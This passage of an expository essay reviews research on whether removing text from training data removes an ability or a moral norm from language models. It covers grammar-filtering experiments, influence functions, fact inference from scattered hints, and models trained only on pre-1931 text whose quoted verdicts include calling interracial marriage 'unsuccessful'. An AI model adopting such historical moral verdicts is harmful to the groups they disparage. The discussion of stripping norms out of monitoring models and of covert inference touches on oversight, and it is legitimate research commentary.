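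Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, carried out that kind of removal for a different ability. Google's PaLM could translate, although its developers hadn't deliberately included translations in its training text. The text was multilingual by design, so the researchers checked whether it also contained translations by accident. They looked for passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, then searched each one for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. About 1.4% of passages in the training text were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair, for a total of more than 30 million pairs.

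The researchers then trained smaller versions of PaLM without the passages they had detected. A one-billion-parameter model's score for translating widely used languages such as French and German into English fell by 7.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares a translation with a human one. An eight-billion-parameter model lost only two or three points in several tests.

The larger model's remaining ability could have come from missed evidence. The search couldn't detect translations of single words or phrases, and 20 of the 100 English-French passages the researchers read contained text that was related in meaning but wasn't a translation, such as a summary. The larger model could also have worked out more of the correspondence between the languages from separate French and English texts. Briakou and colleagues didn't try to distinguish these explanations. Someone who filtered out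 condemnations of lying and found that the norm against lying weakened less in a large model than in a small one would face the same two explanations.

### Models that match with very little leakage

A more recent study, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), supports the second kind of explanation. It compared small models that had each learned a single language from a separate corpus, to see whether an English model and a German model, for example, organise what they have learned in the same way.

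The researchers gave pairs of models sentences that were translations of each other and recorded the models' internal activity. They then compared the geometry of each pair's activity, using a measure on which 1 means identical. Across 36 pairs of languages, the average score on one set of sentences was 0.78. It fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that they no longer corresponded. A single rotation was enough to line up one model's activity with another's, and the nearest match to a sentence was then its translation 89% of the time.

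They also tested whether a model could use the rotated activity. They gave the German model the start of a sentence about one country's capital. At the country's name, they replaced the model's internal activity with rotated activity from the English model reading about a different country. This made the second country's capital a more probable answer in German in 85% of cases. The German model's own activity for the second country had this effect in 98% of cases, and random activity did in about half.

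Leaked English could have produced some of this similarity, so Zhou and colleagues audited the training text. They found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' corpora and judged this too little to explain the results, though they allow that it may have contributed slightly. Even a share that small might matter, since RoBERTa seems to have benefited from languages that made up 0.15% or less of its corpus. But RoBERTa's corpus was about 160 times as large, so it had up to 240 megabytes of a single foreign language, while these models had around a megabyte of English, or roughly two novels. The similarity also held between languages other than English, such as Chinese and Arabic.

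The researchers needed thousands of translated sentences to find each rotation, and the models couldn't have computed it on their own, so the results don't mean that the German model understood English. The models shared an arrangement of meanings, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the structure of language and the world it describes. An ability that survives filtering may therefore come from leakage or from similar content in the remaining text.

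### Why a norm is harder to audit

An auditor checking a corpus for benchmark questions starts with a complete list of them. Even the search for reworded problems began from that list, and the language model that judged the candidates could compare each one with a particular original. "Lying is wrong" has no such original. An auditor could write a thousand sentences that condemn lying, search for passages with a similar meaning and find plenty of denunciations. But the search could miss the passage about the horse dealer whom nobody believes about the weather, which is probably more similar to other passages about horses than to the auditor's sentences.

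Language-model judges are also less reliable when the two texts are more loosely related. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their language model's judgments with their own on 190 pairs. The model recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same problem, but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was only part of the other. Much of the evidence for a norm is similarly partial, and people would disagree about it more than programmers do about code.

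A condemnation of lying is harder to detect than foreign text or later text that leaks into a historical corpus. Foreign text differs from English in its words and spelling, so a detector can look for it line by line. Later text sometimes mentions a date or an invention from after the period the corpus covers.

Testing the model may not help an auditor either. Yao and colleagues exposed memorised answers by replacing the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. A model that understands the questions should find this version easier, but one that has memorised the answers may do worse because it has learned every option as correct. The method relies on the difference between memorising an answer and knowing how to reach it, and with a norm there may be no such difference to detect. A model that picked up "lying is wrong" from a few leaked sermons could apply it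 to an unfamiliar case, such as a car sale, just as readily as a model that had worked it out from stories about broken promises.

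## What the remaining text still teaches

If a filter removed every condemnation of lying, and a model trained on the remaining text still preferred an honest car sale to a dishonest one, the model must have learned that preference from indirect evidence. Nobody can build such a filter for lying, but linguists can come close for grammar, so their experiments are the best way to see how much a model can learn about something missing from its training text.

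### Grammar with the examples removed

In filtered-corpus training, linguists remove the direct evidence for a grammatical pattern from a corpus, then compare a model trained on the remaining text with one trained on the full corpus. They test both models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The two versions of the car sale are the same kind of test for a moral value.

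In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days". These phrases are rare, and they are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models trained on a modest amount of text learned the pattern even when that text contained no examples of it. Misra and Mahowald trace this to related constructions that were still in the text, such as "a few days", where "a" also comes before a plural noun.

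Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 15 grammatical patterns, using about 83 million words of English Wikipedia. They preferred filters that removed too much to ones that removed too little. Even so, Dai and colleagues describe the effects on the models as generally modest. Jumelet's doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), includes a chapter on the method and also concludes that language models can generalise from indirect evidence.

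One of the 15 patterns concerns pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". To choose correctly, a model has to connect the pronoun with "adults" and ignore "Victoria", which is closer. The filter removes sentences in which a pronoun like "themselves" refers to a subject containing a clause like "who left Victoria". These make up about 0.01% of the corpus. Simpler sentences, such as "The adults noticed themselves", stay in.

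In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 50 million words, about as much as a young child might hear. Most of the text was transcribed speech. They removed the direct evidence for four kinds of rule that many linguists thought children could not learn from what they hear. With 10 million words, transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) scored above chance on all four. The best score was 77.7%, on when "want to" can become "wanna". The score for pronouns like "herself" was only 52.8%, but it rose to 65.1% with 50 million words.

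When Yang and colleagues put the direct evidence back at its natural rate, the scores didn't consistently improve. But that evidence was rare, making up about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and 0.07% for the pronouns. So to the extent that the models trained on ordinary text learned these rules, they also learned them mostly from other sentences.

### Where indirect evidence falls short

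Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) got a mostly negative result in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* They added sentences containing invented words to a 16-million-word corpus, rather than removing sentences, then tested what the model had learned about those words. Suppose the invented word is "wug" and the model should prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". The direct evidence is the correct test sentence itself. A less direct sentence keeps the structure but changes the other words, such as "wug is painting herself". The least direct changes the structure too, such as "wug judges her work".

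Repeating the direct sentences up to 100 times generally taught the model the right answer. Sentences with the same structure but different words also worked for four of the seven grammatical patterns, though more slowly. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped, and for verbs that need an object, adding more of these sentences made the model worse.

That is a harder task than the one in the filtering experiments. The model couldn't learn from anything else in the corpus that "wug" is female, whereas a model that has never read "a beautiful five days" has read a great deal of related English. Oba and colleagues' main experiments also used arbitrary tags as words, without endings. When they used pronounceable made-up nouns with a plural "s", the models scored 81 to 91% on three of the patterns without having seen the nouns before. The models had learned the general rules and could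 apply them to a new word once its ending showed that it was plural, but they couldn't easily learn an arbitrary property of a single word from hints.

The results in *Under the Influence* are harder to reconcile with the filtering experiments. For that paper, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues removed the direct evidence for four patterns from a much larger corpus of 5.6 billion tokens.

| Pattern | Full corpus | Filtered corpus |
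|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% |

Filtering brought the first three to near or below chance. The fourth barely changed, and Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples. So even in grammar, researchers can't always tell whether a model learned from indirect evidence or from examples the filter missed.

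The two groups most likely disagree because they differed in how much they counted as direct evidence. Patil and colleagues' filter for the sentence about Victoria removed one complicated use of "themselves" and kept the simple ones. Sindlinger and colleagues targeted the simple use itself, so a model trained on their filtered corpus had far less to generalise from. Other explanations are possible, because the groups also used different corpora and models, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once.

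The effect of a filter for lying could depend on the same choice. If the filter removes only sentences that call a lie wrong, the model may still learn the norm from closely related sentences such as "She never forgave him for hiding the letters". If it removes those too, the model may not learn the norm at all, as happened with "himself".

### Which sentences do the teaching

Filtering can show that the remaining text teaches a pattern without showing which sentences are responsible. Dai and colleagues looked for them using influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to something a model does. The obvious way to find out would be to remove one sentence, train the model again and see what changes, but their corpus had 2.4 million sentences. An influence function estimates the outcome from a model that has already been trained:

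*f*(*θ*₋ᵢ) − *f*(*θ*) ≈ (1/*N*) *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *gᵢ*

Here *θ* stands for the trained weights, *θ*₋ᵢ for the weights the model would have had without sentence *i*, and *N* for the number of training sentences. The function *f* measures the model's error on the minimal pairs. The gradient *gᵢ* lists how the error on sentence *i* changes when each weight changes slightly, and the gradient *q* lists the same for the error on the minimal pairs. If the two gradients point in the same direction, a small change to the weights that lowers one error also lowers the other. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training error rises when the weights move away from their trained values, so *H*⁻¹ gives more importance to changes that raise the training error less. A positive result means that the model would do worse on the minimal pairs without sentence *i*.

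For a model with 67 million weights, *H* has about 67 million rows and 67 million columns, so Dai and colleagues had to approximate it. They also rescaled the scores to keep sentences with very large gradients from dominating. The formula is only approximate for neural networks, so they checked the rankings by retraining.

They trained five models that differed only in their starting weights. For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 patterns, they ranked every sentence by influence, set aside the direct evidence and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then trained new models without those sentences, and others without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They tested the models on different minimal pairs from those used for the ranking.

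Removing the influential sentences did more damage than removing random ones for every pattern and every model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table shows four of the patterns.

| Pattern | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | Indirect evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "those horses", not "that horses" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", not "don't" | 90.1% | 90.1% | 80.4% |
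| "Carlos said that Lori helped him", not "himself" | 77.4% | 77.9% | 61.7% |
| "Only Bill would ever complain", not "Even Bill" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |

The biggest losses were mostly in patterns the models had learned poorly to begin with. Dai and colleagues think these patterns depended on a small set of sentences or on fragile regularities. Models that had learned a pattern well usually kept most of it, as with "those horses". Models presumably learn the norm against lying well, so removing the best 2.5% of its indirect evidence might only weaken it.

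Direct evidence made up less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for 14 of the 15 patterns, and 34% for the other. These shares understate how much direct evidence matters. For ten of the patterns, the corpus contained fewer than 60,000 direct examples, so they couldn't have filled the list, and for the sentence about Victoria there were only a few hundred. Direct examples were also much more common near the top of the ranking. For sentences like "There are few cars", they made up about 1% of the corpus, 15% of the top 60,000 and 90% of the top 100. One direct example usually has more influence than one indirect example, but there are far more indirect ones.

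The influential sentences tended to share grammatical structure with the test sentences. They met some of the filter's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences did. Shared vocabulary mattered much less, and removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar words usually had little effect. For the test sentence "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", one helpful sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which is about a different subject but uses "themselves" in a similar way.

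This evidence was also fairly specific to each pattern. Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern typically lowered scores on other patterns by 0.3 points. The average drop was 2.2 points when the other pattern belonged to the same grammatical family, such as subject-verb agreement, and 0.4 points when it didn't.

Some of what Dai and colleagues call indirect evidence would, under a stricter definition, be direct evidence that their filters missed. Three of the filters remove a pattern only when it appears with words from the test's vocabulary. "Those products" counted as indirect evidence for "those horses" because "products" wasn't in that vocabulary. A similar filter for lying might remove "liar" but leave "fibber" in the text as indirect evidence. Dai and colleagues also didn't read a sample of the sentences to see how many direct examples their filters had missed. When they removed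 the indirect evidence, they left the direct evidence in the corpus, so their results don't show what a model would learn without either.

### Inferring Paris from distances

Models can also infer facts from indirect evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and Paris, which the text called only "City 50337". The well-known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance was enough to identify Paris, but only Paris fit all of them. The researchers did this with five cities, using about 5,000 examples for each, and then asked the model what each place was. It named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick out a typical food of the city's country from those of neighbouring countries, it put 57% of its probability on the right answer.

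The model did this without writing out any reasoning and without the distances in its prompt. It did much worse when the researchers gave it up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training it on them.

A second task is closer to how stories convey a norm, because the evidence was only statistical. In fiction, some liars prosper and others end badly, and a reader has to notice which happens more often. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of single coin flips, with some coins landing heads 70% of the time and others 80%. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models weren't accurate in absolute terms, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave the 80% answer a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did.

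The models did worse when the hidden information was more complicated. After training on a function's inputs and outputs, they could usually write down a simple rule such as *x* + 14, but they had trouble with rules that combined multiplication and addition. They did worst when the data came from two unnamed functions, where they identified the right pair more often than chance but still performed poorly. A name like "City 50337" may give a model somewhere to store what it learns, and it also signals that there is something to find out.

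Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about anything dangerous, because those inferences would be much more complex. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and current models are far more capable than either, so those models' failures are a poor guide to what a model could infer now.

The experiment also differs from filtering in a more important way. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, including where it is and what people eat there, so it only had to work out which city the number stood for. A model trained from scratch on filtered text would have no known norm against lying to match the hints to. But it would know from other text what it means to mislead someone and what it means for something to be wrong, and it could put the norm together from those. The models in *Connecting the Dots* similarly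 learned rules like *x* + 883, which they had probably seldom seen before but could build from ordinary addition.

### Facts in ordinary text

Treutlein and colleagues gave their models thousands of hints about one city in a tidy format. Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well facts survive filtering in ordinary text, which is messier. Each fact linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. A model got credit for a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings.

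For each fact that the model trained on the full text had learned, the researchers removed every sentence containing both names in the fact. If a name was fairly uncommon, they also removed every other sentence that mentioned it. A model trained on all of English Wikipedia knew 20.5% of the 3,221 facts, and a model trained on the filtered version knew 17.3%. On their other corpus, the score fell from 18.8% to 15.1%.

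These small drops understate the effect. The full Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 facts, and the filtered model failed on 261 of them, or about two fifths. The average fell by only 3.2 points because the filtered model also got some facts right that the full model had got wrong. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw could make Prague the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic, because the model no longer ranked Warsaw above it.

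About 400 facts survived the removal of the sentences that most plainly supported them. The researchers may have missed some supporting sentences because they did not recognise every way of referring to a person or place. The models may also have guessed some answers correctly. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues (2025), who also found that models recalled facts when no training passage had been matched to both names. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to some answers being likely in general and to models transferring knowledge from related facts. The influence scores fit that explanation. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

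Neither model learned these facts well. The model trained on the full corpus learned only a fifth of the facts it had a fair chance to learn, and a weakly learned fact may appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to the filter. The comparison also uses only one training run per corpus. A larger model that had learned most of the facts well might lose more of them, or infer more of them from the remaining text.

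Removing more text works better. Sindlinger and colleagues describe two studies in which models were retrained after names in the training text were removed or disguised (Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026; Cohen and colleagues, 2026). This suppressed the facts about whoever or whatever was named. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that passages where two names occur together don't fully account for how a model learns the connection between them. For lying, the equivalent of removing a name would be removing every mention of anyone misleading anyone, with or without disapproval.

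### How far norms resemble grammar

In several ways, a norm is better placed than a grammatical pattern to survive filtering. Norms come in families, as grammatical patterns do, and in Dai and colleagues' study, related patterns shared about twice as much of their indirect evidence as unrelated ones. The norm against lying belongs to a large family that includes norms against fraud, slander, cheating and breaking promises. Condemnations of these acts often give a reason that also applies to lying, which is that somebody relied on what they were told. A passage about a broken promise therefore contains much of what a condemnation of lying would contain, just as the sentence about ESPN contains much of what the test about the patients requires.

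The family also shares words such as "trust", "honest" and "betray", which apply to lies and to many other things. Liga and colleagues found that models seem to use the same attention heads for many kinds of verdict. To judge lies, models would then only need to connect lying with what they have learned about being wronged, without a separate mechanism.

Grammar is much easier to learn from hints than a moral value is. Nearly every English sentence gives a model some practice with subjects and verbs, while most sentences about tractors or interest rates give it no practice in judging conduct.

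Grammar is also more regular than moral behavior. Edited text almost never contains "those horse", so a model can learn that the phrase is wrong from its absence. A model can't learn that lying is wrong this way, because people in novels, newspapers and history books often lie, and their lies often succeed. It can only learn this from how people react to the lie or what happens to the liar.

The tests also differ. A grammar test compares how probable a model finds two sentences, which is very close to what the model does in training, so a model that predicts text well will usually do well on it. The same model might not rate the dishonest car sale as worse, because, like the historian of duelling, it could know about a norm without judging by it. Indirect evidence may be better at teaching a model what people resent than at teaching it to judge those things wrong. If so, a filter might remove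 the judgment while leaving much of the knowledge.

Finally, the rest of the corpus may not imply a particular norm, just as Maiwald and colleagues' protein models usually didn't learn enough about a missing virus family from related viruses. For example, guests at formal British dinners pass the port to the left. A reader could know a great deal about courtesy, wine and dinner parties and still be unable to work out the direction.

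When a norm is contested, the remaining text can support either side. Many people believe that eating meat is wrong, and one argument for this starts from the widely shared view that it is wrong to make animals suffer. But most people hold that view and eat meat anyway. A model trained on text with no arguments for vegetarianism would still be trained on plenty of text about kindness to animals and plenty of recipes for lamb. It is hard to say which would affect the model more.

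### Which norms would be easiest to remove

Sindlinger and colleagues say their method can isolate a target only if a filter can pick it out and the model learns it from particular examples rather than from many in combination. They call this an idealisation, and they chose grammatical patterns that seemed likely to meet both conditions. Even so, filtering had almost no effect on how well the model learned the pattern in "There are few cars".

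The rule about port meets both conditions. Text about it almost always mentions port or a decanter, so a filter could find nearly all of it without removing much else. No other norm implies the rule, and breaking it harms nobody, so stories don't teach it by showing harm. Many rules of dress, diet, ritual and formal address should be about as easy to remove. Comparing them with the gender of an invented word or with a family of viruses leads to the same prediction, because in both cases the model needed evidence about that particular word or family.

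Lying meets neither condition, and the same is probably true of cruelty and theft. People condemn all three in ordinary words and in passing, and the norms against them are related to many other norms. All three also do visible harm, so even a text with no moral words would show their victims losing money or crying.

The norm against informing on colleagues, which a developer might want to remove from a monitoring model, falls somewhere in between. It has some vocabulary of its own, such as "snitch" and "grass", but it also draws on loyalty, and a filter that removed everything about loyalty would remove most war novels. Because people disagree about the norm, the text left after filtering out contempt for snitches would still include a good deal of praise for whistleblowers, which would help the developer in this case.

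The details of a norm like the one against lying should be easier to remove than its core. Stories about betrayal and lost trust might be enough for a model to infer that a car seller who deceives a buyer does something wrong. The model is less likely to learn from them that a guest is allowed to praise a bad dinner, or that a witness who stays silent is judged differently from one who lies. These details vary between cultures and depend partly on convention, so a model would probably have to read about them.

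## Models trained only on old text

The filters in these experiments all depend on a person or a classifier recognising the text to remove. A date cutoff avoids that problem. If a developer trains a model only on text from before 1800, nobody has to identify the passages that express a norm that spread in the 1950s. The cutoff removes the sermons that state the norm and also the text that only implies it, such as jokes, court reports and stories in which people get what they deserve.

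Training only on old text can remove a norm only if the norm became widespread after the text was written. It can't remove the norm against lying, which is older than any usable corpus. But opinion on slavery, votes for women and colonial rule changed greatly over the last three centuries, and much of the debate took place in print.

### The proposal and the first models

Owain Evans calls these models "vintage". In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans considers training cutoffs ranging from AD 200 to 2019. Early cutoffs are harder because little text survives from before them, and a modern model might need 50 trillion words. One remedy is to have a language model paraphrase the old documents to produce more text with the same content. A modern model could introduce modern ideas into the paraphrases, so Evans suggests first training a weak model on clean old text, then using it to write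 the extra text for a stronger one.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest language model they know of that was trained only on old text. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on recent web text.

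Luo, Shinnick and colleagues released TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, in June 2026 (*A Language Model from 1913*). Its corpus of 54 billion tokens runs from 1700 to 1913, and nearly 98% of it comes from books in Harvard's library. Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Its developers, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can remove a modern model's knowledge of what happened later, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed.

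Two smaller projects cover other languages. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model with just under a billion parameters, trained on 12,262 Chinese books selected as dating from before 1840. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes Polish models with up to 349 million parameters, trained on about 3.1 billion words published from 1800 to 1918.

### How later text gets in

A date cutoff works only if the documents are dated correctly. A library catalogue may list every volume of a journal or series under the year of the first, so volumes published decades later pass the filter. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, probably from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An early version of the model also produced text stating that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation. The researchers traced this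 to the Journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The passage they found credits Martin Luther King's movement with the Act, so one wrong date had let in a favourable account of a moral change that came half a century after the cutoff.

Old Chinese books often have no publication date. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, in the sixth century because his surname matched the name of the Liang dynasty. In the Polish project, 13 items turned out to be scans from a lending collection of modern editions, and the catalogue's date field hadn't flagged any of them.

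A correctly dated work can also contain later additions, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. One medical classic in Liu's cleaned corpus still has 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Similarly, a translation may be newer than the original work. Kocur's corpus includes 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s, because the library that supplied them classifies works by literary period, not by translation date.

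The third source of leakage is transcription software, which turns images of printed pages into text. Conventional software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the text raises this to 70%. Newer tools, which use language models that can read images, make fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts into the old text. The developers of talkie are therefore building their own transcription system.

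The measured amounts of leakage are small. Kocur estimates that the later text remaining from one of two sources makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole corpus. Liu found four entire books that may date from after the cutoff, about 0.05% of the corpus, plus scattered later prefaces and notes whose total size is unknown. But in a corpus the size of talkie's, 0.05% would be 130 million tokens.

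Even better filters make mistakes. Levine and colleagues screened every document for word sequences that suggested a later date, yet when they asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Filters can also wrongly reject old text. Kocur had to allow for a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968, and for an encyclopedia in which the software had misread 1289 as 1989. A moral opinion from later text usually contains no date or proper name, so these methods are even less likely to catch it.

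### Why a model can fail the test and still have seen the text

Luo and colleagues built a test from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They used it in two ways. The first measures how much an event surprises a model:

bits per byte = −log₂ *P*(description) / length of the description in bytes

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to a short description of the event and its year. A higher figure means the description was harder for the model to predict. TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, and talkie's averaged 1.14 and 1.61. An ordinary modern model showed no such rise at these dates. The cutoffs clearly had an effect, but an average across a thousand later events would hardly change if the training text had described a few dozen of them.

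The second measure is recall. The researchers described 1,744 events and asked the model to explain each one and give its year. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could explain and date all of these events correctly, and it also graded the answers. The strict standard requires the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The lenient standard requires only the detail, so a lucky guess can pass.

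| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, strict | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, chat | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

("Earlier" and "later" refer to each model's own cutoff. The last row is for the chat version trained on the larger of two sets of examples.)

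TypewriterLM's chat version fails the strict standard on 94% of the earlier events, which its corpus could easily have covered. Its failure on a later event is therefore weak evidence that the corpus doesn't mention that event. Similarly, talkie's base model presumably had much of the knowledge that its chat version shows, since both had the same pretraining, but it couldn't produce that knowledge in answer to a question.

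Talkie recalled none of the 1,025 later events by the strict standard, although its developers had published its answer about Roosevelt. A model can therefore get a perfect score on this test even when its corpus is known to be contaminated.

Liu trained two small models on the same text up to 1840, but added later court records and other books to one model's corpus, enlarging it by 2.7%. Liu then measured how surprising chronicles of Chinese history were to each model, relative to a modern model. By this measure, events after 1840 were 1.33 times as surprising as events up to 1820 for the model without the additions, and 1.16 times as surprising for the model with them. The two models' results began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records start. The test can therefore detect a large, concentrated addition, but none of Liu's tests revealed the late books, prefaces and notes that the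 audit had found in the main corpus. Liu explains that a small leak is hard to see in a model that has little information about the period anyway.

All these tests check for knowledge of events. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked into TypewriterLM without their test detecting them, because finding them would require prompting the model for particular answers and judging each one.

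### Modern values can return in post-training

Post-training requires example conversations between a chatbot and its user, but none exist from 1930. Levine and colleagues instead made questions and answers from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables.

The next two stages used modern models from Anthropic. In the first, talkie wrote answers to invented requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and training made the preferred answers more likely. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the second, Claude Opus 4.6 held conversations with talkie, and the researchers fine-tuned talkie on a selection of them.

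Sonnet judged how well talkie followed instructions, and the developers don't report telling it to reward modern opinions. But a judge's other preferences can also affect its ratings. If talkie gave two equally clear answers about the duties of a wife, and Sonnet rated the less severe one slightly higher, repeated training would make talkie less severe. Something similar happened with style. After this process, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern chatbots. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use historical models as judges instead.

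Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's answers. Every example answer had to come from a passage written before 1914 and could use only words from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke the rule. Some of the longer conversations quote speeches from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864 word for word. However, Claude wrote the first thousand questions, and a modern language model helped select the examples. The vocabulary rule can't prevent that model's preferences from affecting the selection.

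A researcher studying moral judgment could avoid all this by testing the base model. But base models answer questions badly, as the recall scores show, so a strange answer might reflect the period or just the model's failure to understand the task.

### What the models approve and condemn

A search found no studies that measure these models' judgments of slavery, women's suffrage or colonial rule. The closest is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026), which compares talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 12 contested moral questions, including paid work for married women, women in high political office, interracial marriage, contraception and the death penalty.

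The researchers adapted questions from old opinion polls and removed the moral words. A 1936 poll question, for instance, became an unfinished sentence about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support the household. Each model gave a one-word verdict and then a short reason. Because a model can answer differently each time, the researchers drew 25 random answers to each question, plus the model's single most predictable answer, and generally took the most common verdict as its position.

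The two models gave opposite answers to 10 of the 12 questions. In the published examples, talkie's answers describe the death penalty for murder and spanking misbehaving children as "justifiable", and interracial marriage as "unsuccessful".

This is the best available evidence that a cutoff changes moral verdicts, but it doesn't show by how much. Yakura and colleagues chose contested questions, some because public opinion on them had changed a lot, so the two models might agree on most other moral matters. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side, and the researchers made it choose between two options. It is also much more capable than talkie and had different post-training. The researchers note that talkie's modern twin would make a fairer comparison. The paper also describes talkie as instruction-tuned in one place and as not instruction-tuned in another, so it is unclear whether Claude's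 judgments influenced the answers.

They also compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available polls. Its verdicts matched the majority view on five of the eight questions that came from Gallup, which is little better than chance. The polls date from 1936 or later, so opinion may have shifted between talkie's cutoff and the polls, and one of the mismatches, on abortion, involved a narrower question.

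The study mainly tested whether talking to talkie changes how people see the past, and 121 of its 240 participants talked to it. Many asked about the rights of women and racial minorities, and often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups. The paper doesn't report how many pointed this out. These exchanges suggest that a model can learn a general principle from its training text without applying it as later readers would, which counts against the idea that a missing norm can always be inferred from the rest of a corpus.

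The only evidence on colonial rule concerns word associations. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) maps how a model of nineteenth-century text represents fifty terms about civilisation and empire. "Progress" lies close to "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary" in this map, whereas in a modern model's map it lies near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". The nineteenth-century arrangement is consistent both with writing that claims conquest brought progress and with writing that denies it.

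The other projects provide descriptions but no measurements. Göttlich and colleagues report that models with a strict cutoff reproduce the moral judgments of their period more reliably than modern models given historical prompts. Kocur warns that the Polish models produce antisemitic statements.

Even clear results on these questions would be hard to interpret as the removal of a norm. Old text contains earlier norms in place of later ones, along with arguments for them. For example, talkie's view of mixed marriages is one that people held and defended in print. In this respect, a cutoff is more like adding contrary text to a corpus than filtering it. A cutoff also removes later science. A model trained on the racial theories of the 1920s may produce objections to a marriage because of false claims about heredity, and its answer might change if someone corrected those claims.

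### Norms that were already in print

Textbooks give dates for the abolition of slavery and for women's suffrage, but training a model only on text from before those dates would not remove the arguments for either change, because people had been publishing them for a long time. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, and the United States abolished slavery in 1865. American women gained a constitutional right to vote in 1920.

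Samuel Sewall, a judge in Boston, published a pamphlet against slavery in 1700, the year TypewriterLM's corpus begins. Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* appeared in 1792 and *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in 1852. The corpus also includes British parliamentary debates from 1802 onwards, which should cover the end of the slave trade and John Stuart Mill's attempt to win women the vote in 1867. Critics of colonial rule had also published a good deal by then, and J. A. Hobson's *Imperialism* followed in 1902.

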